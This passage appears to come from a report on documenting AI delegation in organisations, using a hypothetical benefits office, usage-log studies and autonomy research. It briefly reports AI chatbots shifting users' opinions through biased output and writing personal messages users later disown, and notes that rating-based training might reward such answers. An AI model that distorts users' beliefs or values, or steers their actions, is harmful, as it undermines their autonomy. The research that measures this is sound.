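Australia's experience suggests that legal duties to inform the public do not ensure disclosure. Its information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true if a fee calculator does not count as AI. The commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, from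 simple calculators to machine learning. An office that builds its inventory from tasks avoids much of this argument, because it has to record who or what calculates the fee, whether or not the tool counts as AI.

### Agent registries and permission lists

A company that runs many AI agents may keep a registry that lists each agent's name, owner, tools and access rights. Microsoft announced one in November 2025 as part of Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents. Security staff can use such a registry to find an agent and shut it off, but it may not show what work the agent does. An entry for "claims-assistant-3", with permission to read case files and write letters, could describe an agent that requests missing payslips or one that denies claims.

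A permission list is a list of the actions an AI system may take, with the human approval each one requires. Some coding agents already work from one. In Claude Code, for instance, users can sort actions into those the agent may take freely, those it must ask about and those it may not take. A hypothetical list for the office's drafting software might look like this:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
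| Read the claim file and the calculated entitlement | Allowed |
| Save a draft decision | Allowed |
| Issue a decision | Allowed once a caseworker approves that decision |
| Open another claimant's file | Forbidden |
| Change a payment | Forbidden |
| Change this list | Forbidden; only the head of claims may do so |

Software enforces the list, so when the list forbids an action the program needs, the work stops. A caseworker complains, and the error is found quickly. Nobody complains when a permission is too broad, so that kind of error can last for years.

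The permission list is a good record of permitted delegation, but it has to be linked to the task map, because permission to read a payslip does not show whether the software checks documents, calculates entitlement or looks for fraud. The list also does not show how the permissions are used in practice. Even the access records can mislead if an agent works through a caseworker's own account, because they will list the agent's actions under the caseworker's name.

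### What a yearly count misses

Some agents exist only for as long as one piece of work takes. In a hypothetical case, the office starts a new agent for each of its 2,000 weekly claims, and each agent runs for 12 minutes before shutting down. The office would run 104,000 agents in a year, but only two or three at a time if the work were spread evenly around the clock. A list of every agent would be of little use. The office can instead register the task, the configuration from which it starts the agents, their permissions and their owner, and use its logs to count the agents.

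A yearly inventory can also miss a use completely. OMB requires agencies to list uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or retired, but it defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory. An agency could start a pilot in February, end it in October and never have to list it, even if it affected people throughout. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year, which would catch such a pilot.

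AI features inside purchased software are even easier to overlook. OMB's rules cover AI embedded in other systems, whoever developed it, but an agency has to notice the feature before it can report it. A supplier may add a "summarise" button to a case-management system in a routine update, without a new contract, invoice or user account. If caseworkers start reading the summary instead of the file, the office has delegated part of the analysis without anyone deciding to. The office could require suppliers to announce such features and leave them switched off until the owner has updated the record, and it could repeat the walk through an ordinary claim after each major update.

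### A complete record for one task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a template that comes closer to a full task record than the public forms do. One half describes how people oversee the AI system, and the other describes the task under four headings: the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation. The record below fills in the task half for "drafting the decision" in the benefits office. The rows marked "Added" contain information that the public schemes omit or leave to free text. All the details are invented.

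| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goals | A lawful decision on each claim, with reasons the claimant can follow |
| Task | Risks | Wrong refusal or amount; reasons that do not match the file; late decision |
| Task | Outcomes measured | Days to decision; share of decisions changed on appeal |
| AI system | Core properties | Language model inside the case-management system, version 6.2 |
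| AI system | Functionality | Selects the legal ground and writes the decision |
| AI system | Inputs and outputs | Takes the claim form, document check and calculated entitlement; produces a draft with reasons |
| AI system | Level of autonomy | Level 5: issues the decision once a caseworker approves it |
| AI system | Known limitations | Sometimes treats a lodger as a partner; repeats errors from the document check |
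| People | Abilities | 20 caseworkers trained in benefits law, six of whom have never written a decision without the software |
| People | Authority | May edit, reject or escalate any draft |
| People | Responsibilities | Compare the draft with the file before approving it |
| People | Intentions | Make correct decisions; meet a target of 20 drafts a day |
| Organisation | Structure | Caseworkers report to team leaders, who report to the head of claims |
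| Organisation | Rules and constraints | Decision within 14 days; written reasons for every refusal |
| Added | Delegation by stage | Acquiring information, analysing it and issuing the decision: full; choosing the decision: part |
| Added | Judgements within the task | Whether two people live as a couple; whether an explanation for missing papers is credible |
| Added | Practised delegation | Last month, caseworkers approved 99% of drafts unchanged, spent a median of 70 seconds on each, and opened a source document for 22% |
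| Added | Tasks it depends on | Checking documents; calculating entitlement |
| Added | Affected persons | Claimants and their households, who may lose rent money after a wrong refusal; they can appeal to a caseworker who did not approve the decision |
| Added | Owner | Head of claims, by name, who answers for the task and for this record |
| Added | Power to halt | Any team leader can suspend drafting; nobody has yet done so |
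| Added | Review | After any change to the software, rules or permissions, and at least every six months; last checked 2 September 2026 |

Gaube and colleagues include people affected by the AI system under "people", but their prompts about abilities, authority and responsibilities suit staff better than claimants, who have no duties in this process. For a claimant, the important questions are how a mistake would affect her and how she can have it corrected, so the record has a separate row for affected persons.

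The practice row shows that caseworkers opened no source document for 78% of the drafts, although they are supposed to compare each draft with the file. The owner can investigate why. Many of those claims may have been simple enough to approve from the screen. But the same record shows that caseworkers have a target of 20 drafts a day and that some have never written a decision unaided, and either could also be an explanation.

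The office would not have to publish all of this. The UK government's guidance warns that too much detail about a fraud-detection tool could help people evade it, and says a partly redacted record is generally better than none. Deciding whether to publish the known limitations is harder. The supplier might want them kept private, but a claimant whom the software has wrongly identified as her landlord's partner has an obvious interest in reading them.

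### Whether anyone uses the records

There is some evidence that people use the public records, though most of it concerns outsiders. GAO selected 12 agencies for a review of generative AI because they had publicly reported using it, then examined the inventories of 11 of them. Journalists at FedScoop used the 2025 inventory to question NASA about its sudden increase and its small number of high-impact uses. A sceptical manager might still see all this as paperwork, since staff can fill in a form to meet a deadline and carry on as before.

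People without official powers have also used the inventories. Vota (2026), in *USA*, a blog post on the 2024 inventory, reports that agencies had flagged 227 uses as affecting people's rights or safety, and that 206 of these had received extra time to put the required safeguards in place. Vota's description of this as a 91% non-compliance rate is too strong, because an extension allows an agency to comply later, but the figure still shows how many sensitive systems lacked certified safeguards.

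Writing a record can also help the people who write it. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, documenting the roles and decision thresholds revealed that responsibility could become diffuse between the two designated overseers. However, the researchers were testing their own template, and a busy caseworker may fill it in less carefully.

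In none of these examples did a claimant use an entry to contest a decision, or an office withdraw a permission because of what a record contained. An office could make its records matter more by refusing to run the drafting software unless it has a named owner and an up-to-date entry. It would then have to check the entries against practice, because staff under pressure may find it easier to change the record than the way they work.

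## Finding delegated tasks in usage data and surveys

Interviews and documents reveal the delegation that managers know about. To find the rest, an organisation can take records of what people asked an AI system to do and group them into tasks. AI companies do this with hundreds of thousands of conversations at a time, and an office can do it on a smaller scale. Surveys add information missing from the records, such as which tasks people would like to hand over.

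### From a log to a list of tasks

Suppose the benefits office also gives its 20 caseworkers a general-purpose chatbot for looking up rules and polishing emails. Nobody has entered it in the task map. To learn what caseworkers do with it, the office collects four weeks of logs containing 6,000 conversations. (All of the office's figures in this section are invented.)

Researchers sampling usage data have to choose what to count and which period to cover. An agent that edits one file 200 times appears 200 times in a sample of single actions but once in a sample of conversations. The period matters because work is seasonal. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models, tax-related topics were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Similarly, a sample taken over four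 quiet weeks at an office could miss an annual rent review.

Next, the office removes personal data, including claimants' names, case numbers and caseworkers' identities. Anthropic goes further with its analysis tool, Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model answers set questions about each conversation, the tool groups the answers into categories, and researchers see only the categories. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, each finding has to represent a diverse enough set of users. This protects people but hides rare uses. If the office hid every category with fewer than five caseworkers, it would not learn that three caseworkers ask the chatbot whether claimants are lying.

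A language model then assigns each conversation to a task on a standard list. Anthropic uses O*NET, a US database that describes occupations by the tasks they involve. A shared list lets researchers compare occupations and companies, but the office needs one that matches its own task map. That list would include the office's six tasks, a few other likely ones, and an "other" category. Someone has to look through the "other" category, because unexpected uses will end up there.

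The model also labels the degree of delegation, for example by whether the caseworker asked for wording, for options or for a verdict. The results depend heavily on how the questions are phrased. "Does this conversation concern a decision?" would include a caseworker who only wants her spelling corrected, whereas "Did the chatbot propose the outcome or the reasons?" would not. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2026, when it let three outside research groups design studies using its tool. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations that are more casual than those on Claude. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

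The office can read its own conversations, so it should check a sample by hand. Suppose the model labels 300 of the 6,000 conversations as judging whether a claimant is telling the truth. Reviewers read 100 of these and agree with 80 of the labels. They also read 200 of the other 5,700 and find four that the model missed. Their best estimate of the true number is 300 × 0.8 + 5,700 × 0.02 = 354. Checking only the labelled conversations would have given 240. The correction for missed conversations is rough because it relies on just four of them. The 95% confidence interval for the missed share runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or roughly 30 to 290 conversations.

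Published checks can be less thorough than this. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), one of the three outside groups, studied 249,834 conversations in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. For each question, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations. Accuracy started at 56%, and they rewrote the questions until it reached 100% on the same sample. This shows only that the final questions worked on those ten conversations. Testing them on ten new conversations would still have been a weak check, because a model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right about one time in nine.

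Finally, the office compares the result with its official record:

| Use found in the chatbot logs | Share of conversations | Who makes the choice | In the task map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a caseworker's letter | 46% | The caseworker | No |
| Explaining a benefits rule | 31% | The caseworker, relying on the explanation | No |
| Translating a claimant's message | 12% | The chatbot, since nobody checks the translation | No |
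| Judging whether an explanation is credible | 6% | The caseworker, after reading the chatbot's opinion | No |
| Other | 5% | Varies | No |

Frequency is a poor guide to which of these tasks need attention. Rewording letters is the most common use and probably the least worrying. Judging credibility makes up only 6% of conversations, but the office's record for drafting decisions lists it among the consequential judgements, and some caseworkers now consult a program that nobody approved for that purpose.

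### Automation, augmentation and autonomy

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 covers a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and a million records from the API that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All the data come from one week in November 2025. Over 3,000 different work tasks appeared on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and correcting software errors alone accounted for 6%.

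A model sorted the conversations into five patterns. Anthropic counts two as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user gives Claude a task with minimal back-and-forth, and in "feedback loops", the user hands over the task and gives feedback as needed. The other three are augmentation: learning about a topic, working through a task with Claude, and asking Claude to comment on one's own work. On Claude.ai, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% automation. In the API records, about three-quarters were automation.

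Directive conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Mittal and colleagues cited the first two figures as evidence of growing delegation to Claude Code, but Anthropic reports them for Claude.ai. The November figure also makes the trend look less steady. New features such as persistent memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. Between the August and November samples, Anthropic also changed the model that classifies the conversations. It expects the effect to be modest, but a shift of a few percentage points could be partly due to this change.

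Automation in this sense is a poor indicator of how much discretion the AI has. "Translate this paragraph into French" is fully directive, yet it leaves Claude few decisions to make. The January report therefore added a separate measure of AI autonomy, which rates from 1 to 5 how much decision-making the user hands over. API use was more automated than Claude.ai use, but Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Part of the difference in automation may arise because each API record contains a single request and answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

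The report introduced four other groups of measures: the complexity of a task, the skills involved, its purpose (work, coursework or personal) and whether Claude succeeded. Researchers compared the new classifiers with human ratings on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and claimed only that the classifiers were directionally accurate. An average autonomy rating of 3.5 therefore means little by itself, but comparing two tasks' ratings can be informative.

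The June edition replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that sorts what each conversation produces into more than 30 types, such as explanations, documents and apps. This allowed comparisons of how much autonomy people give the AI when they want the same thing from different products. Autonomy ratings were on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chatbot and Cowork, another Anthropic product, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people handing over more of the work for the same kinds of output. The median chatbot or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained even when both ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models. If the benefits office replaced its chatbot with an agent, the degree of delegation could rise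 even if the tasks stayed the same, so the switch would be a reason to update the task map.

The share of work that people appear to delegate also depends on the definition. Shao, Zhao and colleagues applied the Human Agency Scale to Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. They placed 72% at H4, where the human leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% at H1 or H2, where the AI does the task alone or nearly alone. Half a year earlier, Anthropic had classed 45% of conversations on the same website as automation. Behaviour may have changed in between, but a conversation can also count as automation while the user still directs the work, as with a short request for a translation. The combined H1 and H2 share ranged from 58.7% for creating presentations to 4.9% for personal medical guidance.

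The same study rated the stakes by whether an error could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. Among conversations that contained a task to assess, 44% were rated consequential and another 12% high-stakes. Although a model assigned these ratings from transcripts, they suggest that people use chatbots for more than trivial work. The conversations in the office's chatbot log would be worth rating in the same way, since a heading such as "help with writing" could cover both a holiday notice and a refusal.

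### Approvals and interruptions

Agents can leave a more detailed record than chatbots because the software can log each approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses both Claude Code sessions and API records. The sessions show a piece of work from start to finish, but only for one product, which is used mostly for programming. The API records cover agents built by thousands of customers, but they show only separate tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message), of which Anthropic sampled 998,481.

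Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

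People can give an agent more freedom and also stop it more often, because they now exercise control during the work instead of before each action. For example, a caseworker might use an agent to collect missing papers. In her first week she approves every step, so when it proposes to write to the wrong landlord, she says no and prevents the mistake without an interruption. Months later she lets the agent run, notices that it has opened the wrong file, and stops it. The log now shows both auto-approval and an interruption. This way of working is reasonable for steps she can reverse, but if the agent has already posted a letter, her interruption comes too late.

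Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible but not established. When a model classified the reasons for interrupting, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. None of the figures show whether users interrupted when the agent was wrong.

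The news site The Decoder summarised the result by saying that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The increase looks larger per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) puts a typical session at about four turns. If interruptions were independent, users would interrupt at least once in 19% of such sessions at a rate of 5% per turn, and in 31% at a rate of 9%, which is still a minority.

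Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. It then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic attributes it partly to growing trust and more ambitious requests. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

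In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks found that the model sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, where people can test work before they release it. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the benefits office's task of writing to claimants consists entirely of such actions.

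The study of agentic coding measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Separate figures are more informative than labeling a whole session automated, which is also why the task map rates each stage separately. But this method counts all decisions equally. In the benefits office, relying on an old payslip instead of a new one might count as an execution decision, although it could determine the outcome.

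Anthropic also checked the model's labels for the type of work against records the software creates automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. The benefits office could run a similar check by looking for an issued decision soon after each conversation labelled "drafting a decision".

### Other providers and public forums

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report that weekly users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. How far Codex has displaced ChatGPT depends on whether one measures users or output, because a relatively small group was delegating a great deal of work to Codex. Among people with business accounts who had used either product in the preceding 28 days, 17.3% used Codex, but it generated 63.3%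 of the output.

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. This measure depends on each user's longest request, so it tends to rise when people send more requests. It also doesn't cover whether Codex completed the work. Outside OpenAI, running several agents at once was still uncommon, and about two-thirds of Codex users with business accounts never did so in the week studied.

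The researchers tested another classifier, which sorts users by type of work, by comparing its labels with the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier labelled over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. An employer can run the same test, but job titles at an AI company may be easier to infer from requests than those of caseworkers and their managers.

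Data from a single provider gives a partial view even of common activities. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared published figures for Claude and ChatGPT. At work, people often used ChatGPT to make decisions and to get and interpret information, while advising and teaching also ranked highly among uses of Claude. An office whose staff use both would need both sets of records to map the tasks they delegate.

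Public forums offer some evidence that providers don't control. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Overseeing the agent took little effort at the beginning and end of a run, but more when the agent stopped in the middle to ask a question. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight. A question may prevent an error but also interrupt the person who delegated the task to save time.

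### What people want to hand over

Logs record what people have delegated, which may differ from what they want to delegate. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, surveyed people in the United States about 100 tasks, including medical diagnosis and cleaning the house. The survey had two versions, each with about five responses per task. One asked what help people would want if they did the task themselves, and the other asked what they would want if they had somebody else do it. Respondents chose from four options: no AI, a human who leads with AI assistance, an AI that leads with human assistance, and full automation.

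People most often preferred to lead with AI assisting, and no task had an average close enough to full automation to count as an overall preference for it. With five answers per task, the average could reach that threshold only if at least three people chose full automation, so a minority may have been willing to fully automate some tasks. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.063 for people's own tasks and 0.174 for other people's, so an average of five answers is weak evidence about any single task. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most contentious tasks.

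Lubars and Tan also asked about motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, particularly trust in the machine's ability and in its alignment with the person's values. People were less willing to delegate tasks they thought required social skills or creativity. Risk had no statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. The survey predates today's chatbots, so it is now mainly useful as a baseline. Still, the preference for human leadership resembles the pattern found by Shao, Zhao and colleagues, who placed 72% of Claude.ai conversations at H4, although chatbots encourage that arrangement by waiting for instructions.

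In their 2025 survey, Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with what AI agents can do. They argue that studies of existing usage cannot provide a forward-looking assessment across the whole workforce. Their results divide tasks into four zones:

| | AI is capable | AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want to automate it** | "Green light" for automation | Opportunity for research and development |
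| **Workers do not want to automate it** | "Red light" for automation | Low priority |

The researchers found critical mismatches between what workers wanted and what the technology could do. Usage logs could hide these mismatches. A red-light task may appear often in the logs because a manager introduced the software, while a task that workers would gladly give up may not appear at all because no tool can do it yet. The zones do not show how far people want to delegate, which the survey measured separately with the Human Agency Scale.

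Anthropic has begun to link surveys to usage. For the June edition, it matched the answers of about 9,700 Claude users with up to 20 of each person's sessions. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and their estimates were systematically higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen done with Claude. The two measures differ in kind because the estimates are opinions about what AI could do, not records of use. The sample also leans towards frequent users. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year, so an office that surveyed only its new recruits might get inflated estimates.

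### What the provider, the employer and the worker can see

An AI provider sees conversations but not what happens afterwards. If a caseworker asks Claude to write a refusal, the provider may have the text, but it doesn't know whether the caseworker sent, rewrote or discarded it, or whether the claimant lost her rent money. Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its data had taken place, and a person may later review the work of an agent that appears to work alone. Shao, Zhao and colleagues caution that users may edit an answer after they leave the chat, so the logs may overstate how many people use answers unchanged.

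Providers also decide who may study the data. In the 2026 pilot, the three outside groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that Anthropic might dislike. But Anthropic had the final say on what data to share and reviewed their write-ups for accuracy. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the conversations in each study, and the groups could not check the raw conversations behind their findings.

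An employer can follow a case to its outcome but can see AI use only on the accounts it manages. In the benefits office, its records would not show a caseworker photographing a letter and asking a chatbot on her own phone to summarise it. An anonymous survey might reveal such use. For example, nine of the 20 caseworkers could report having used a private chatbot for a claim in the past month, while the office's network records show only two.

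Workers are less reliable at counting how often they use AI. The same caseworkers might guess that they use the office chatbot five times a day, when 6,000 conversations over 20 working days come to 15 per person a day. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may not remember it as using AI. The office should therefore rely on the log for frequency and on the survey for private use and the reasons behind it. It also needs to keep the results separate from performance reviews. If caseworkers expect managers to judge them by the log, some will switch to their phones, and delegation will appear to fall when it hasn't.

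## Effects on human autonomy

Once an office knows which tasks it has delegated, it can ask how this has affected people, starting with their autonomy. Many guidelines on AI call for the protection of human autonomy, and some treat the growing independence of machines as the threat. The simplest argument for that view has two premises:

1. A person is autonomous only if she makes her own decisions.
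2. A decision that she delegates is not her own.

If every delegation reduced a person's autonomy, an office could estimate the total loss from its task map alone, by adding up how far it had delegated each task.

### A friend who does the shopping

In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, Prunkl defines human autonomy as the effective capacity to act on beliefs, values, motivations and reasons that are in some relevant sense one's own. This requires authenticity, meaning a person's beliefs and values do not come from manipulation or distortion. It also requires agency, meaning she can make and carry out decisions about important aspects of her life and has worthwhile options. A person can meet both requirements without making every decision herself.

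Prunkl then describes Sarah, who is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. Sarah has delegated the choice of groceries, but it would be odd to say that she has given up any autonomy. Nobody forced her to ask John or to eat what he bought. The decision is still hers in the sense that she chose to let John make it, so the premise that a delegated decision is not one's own is false as a general rule.

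A person who delegates a task stays autonomous as long as she has a choice, knows what she is handing over, can take the task back, and still knows how to do it. Sarah would have no choice if her landlord insisted that John do her shopping. If a shop secretly paid John to buy certain brands, she would not know what she had agreed to. If he refused to return her bank card, she could not take the task back. And if she had not shopped for ten years, she might get the card back but not know what to buy or what it should cost.

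Prunkl states the conditions of choice and knowledge directly, as voluntary action and informed consent, and cites Floridi and Cowls for the idea that people should be able to reverse a decision to delegate. The competence condition has to be read loosely, because a patient who can't operate on herself doesn't lose her autonomy by going to a surgeon. She only needs to be able to judge the arrangement well enough to end it or find another surgeon.

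Choice is harder to assess when someone has no real alternative. If Sarah could not have found the time to shop, it is unclear whether her request was voluntary. Prunkl replies that people depend on electricity, on fire and on one another, so hardly anyone would count as autonomous if autonomy meant independence. On this view, the test is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This seems right, but it leaves open how to tell. The other conditions help, because a dependence is easier to defend if the person understands it and can end it.

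The original argument is therefore too strong, but delegation does reduce a person's autonomy when it leaves any of these four conditions unmet. A task map alone isn't enough to determine whether this has happened, because one office may meet all four conditions for its caseworkers while another with identical entries meets none.

### Competence and values within a field

A person can also lose autonomy in one part of life and keep it in the others. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) use the term "domain-specific autonomy" for the capacity to govern one's own actions within a field of skill. It depends on skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in the field) and on forming one's own values and preferences about the work.

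Competence includes recognising when a tool or result may be unreliable. Someone using a shovel can tell if it is broken, and a radiologist pauses when a patient fails to hold his breath during a scan, because the image would be inaccurate. AI systems mostly lack such warning signs, so users often can't tell which outputs to question. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this reduces users' autonomy immediately, even before their skills fade, because they can no longer track whether their decisions serve their own aims. For example, a caseworker who wants to pay every valid claim may approve a wrongful refusal because it reads as fluently as the correct ones.

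Using AI can also change a person's values. Suppose a caseworker believes that claimants deserve the benefit of the doubt. For a year she reads AI-generated summaries that label every missing document an "inconsistency", and she gradually comes to treat missing documents as a sign of dishonesty. People's values often change through experience, and that need not threaten their autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimal test of whether the person could in principle become aware of the change. If she couldn't, she couldn't judge whether it fitted the kind of person she wanted to be.

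Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as evidence that people may not notice when AI shifts their opinions. Participants wrote about social media with help from a language model biased for or against it. They tended to adopt the model's bias, both in their posts and when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. The argument needs stronger evidence, because people who fail to notice a bias in one session may still be able to notice it. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that such shifts build up over years.

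Researchers can also measure values directly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which 200 participants completed a standard values questionnaire several times, before and after conversations about dilemmas. It reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. This does not show that the new priorities are less authentic, because a good conversation with a friend can also change what someone cares about.

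Some losses of domain-specific autonomy are harmless. A programmer who produces better code with an assistant than she ever did alone may not mind that she can no longer write certain code unaided. Buijsman and colleagues are more worried about losing control over decisions and values. They also point out that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and that a calculator's serious failures are easier to spot.

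### When someone else delegates

Sarah made her own arrangement with John, but the caseworker in the benefits office had no choice about the software, because the head of claims bought it. That alone is a small loss of autonomy, since people who take a job generally accept that their employer will choose the tools. It matters more whether the caseworker may depart from the software's advice, and what the consequences are for her if she does.

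Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. Doctors may still prescribe what they think is right, but those who prescribe more than the system advises get the label "overprescriber" and risk losing their licence or even prosecution. An office could produce a milder version of this by requiring caseworkers to justify in writing every draft they reject but none that they approve. As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) puts it, keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the resulting action.

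The claimant, by contrast, has delegated nothing, and the decision on her claim was never hers to make. The software still affects her agency, because a refusal may determine whether she can pay her rent or afford to leave a partner. Prunkl makes the same point about automated loan decisions, which can seriously narrow an applicant's options. A careless caseworker could do the claimant the same harm, so the harm is not specific to automation. But if she doesn't know that software read her tenancy agreement, she may spend her appeal proving her income when the error was about her lodger.

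Her case also shows an ambiguity in the advice that humans should decide what to delegate. Prunkl notes that "humans" might mean users, operators, citizens or everyone, and that each reading would require a system to be designed and governed very differently. The office already follows the advice if "humans" means the head of claims, but has not begun to if it means claimants.

Small delegations can also add up to a dependence that nobody chose. Suppose each of the office's six tasks would take five minutes per claim by hand. (The office's figures in this section are invented.) With 2,000 claims a week, taking back one task would need about 167 hours of work a week, and taking back all six would need 1,000. The 20 caseworkers work a total of 750 hours a week, so the office could reverse any one of its decisions to delegate, but not all six, even if its staff did nothing else. Each decision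 looked reversible when the office made it, but together they left the office dependent on the software.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, is the largest study of how AI use affects autonomy. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

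They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it contains endangered species. It might leave her with accurate facts but pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about. Or she might know the facts and what she wants but be short of time, ask the AI to write her public comment, and submit text that misstates her position.

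A transcript seldom shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses that position.

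One model first removed conversations to which the question barely applied, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table combines rates from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
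| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Risks to actions were the most common at the mild and moderate levels but the least common at the severe level. The definitions may explain this. A conversation counts as severe for actions only if the user hands over many decisions across different areas of life, which rarely happens in a single conversation. For beliefs, fabricated information from the AI can be enough.

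Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have so many conversations that even a low rate can produce many of them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if it had the same rate as Claude.

The risk was much higher in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. The chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships closer to 9.5%. On the same chart, legal and government topics, the closest to a benefits office's work, were at about 3%.

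In the qualitative findings, users were seldom passive. They asked the AI what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. In the most common pattern for actions, Claude wrote complete personal messages, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some regretted it at once and said the message "wasn't me". These users had chosen to delegate and could have stopped at any time, but this was not enough to protect them, possibly because they did not understand what they were giving up until they had sent the message.

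The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. These rates probably understate the problem, because a user who regrets a message may never return to say so, and someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false.

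User ratings were a poor warning sign of disempowerment. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average. Ratings fell below average where the transcript suggested that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but stayed high where users had apparently come to believe something false. Training models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage behaviour that users later regret. The researchers tested this with one of the models that score candidate answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers this model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

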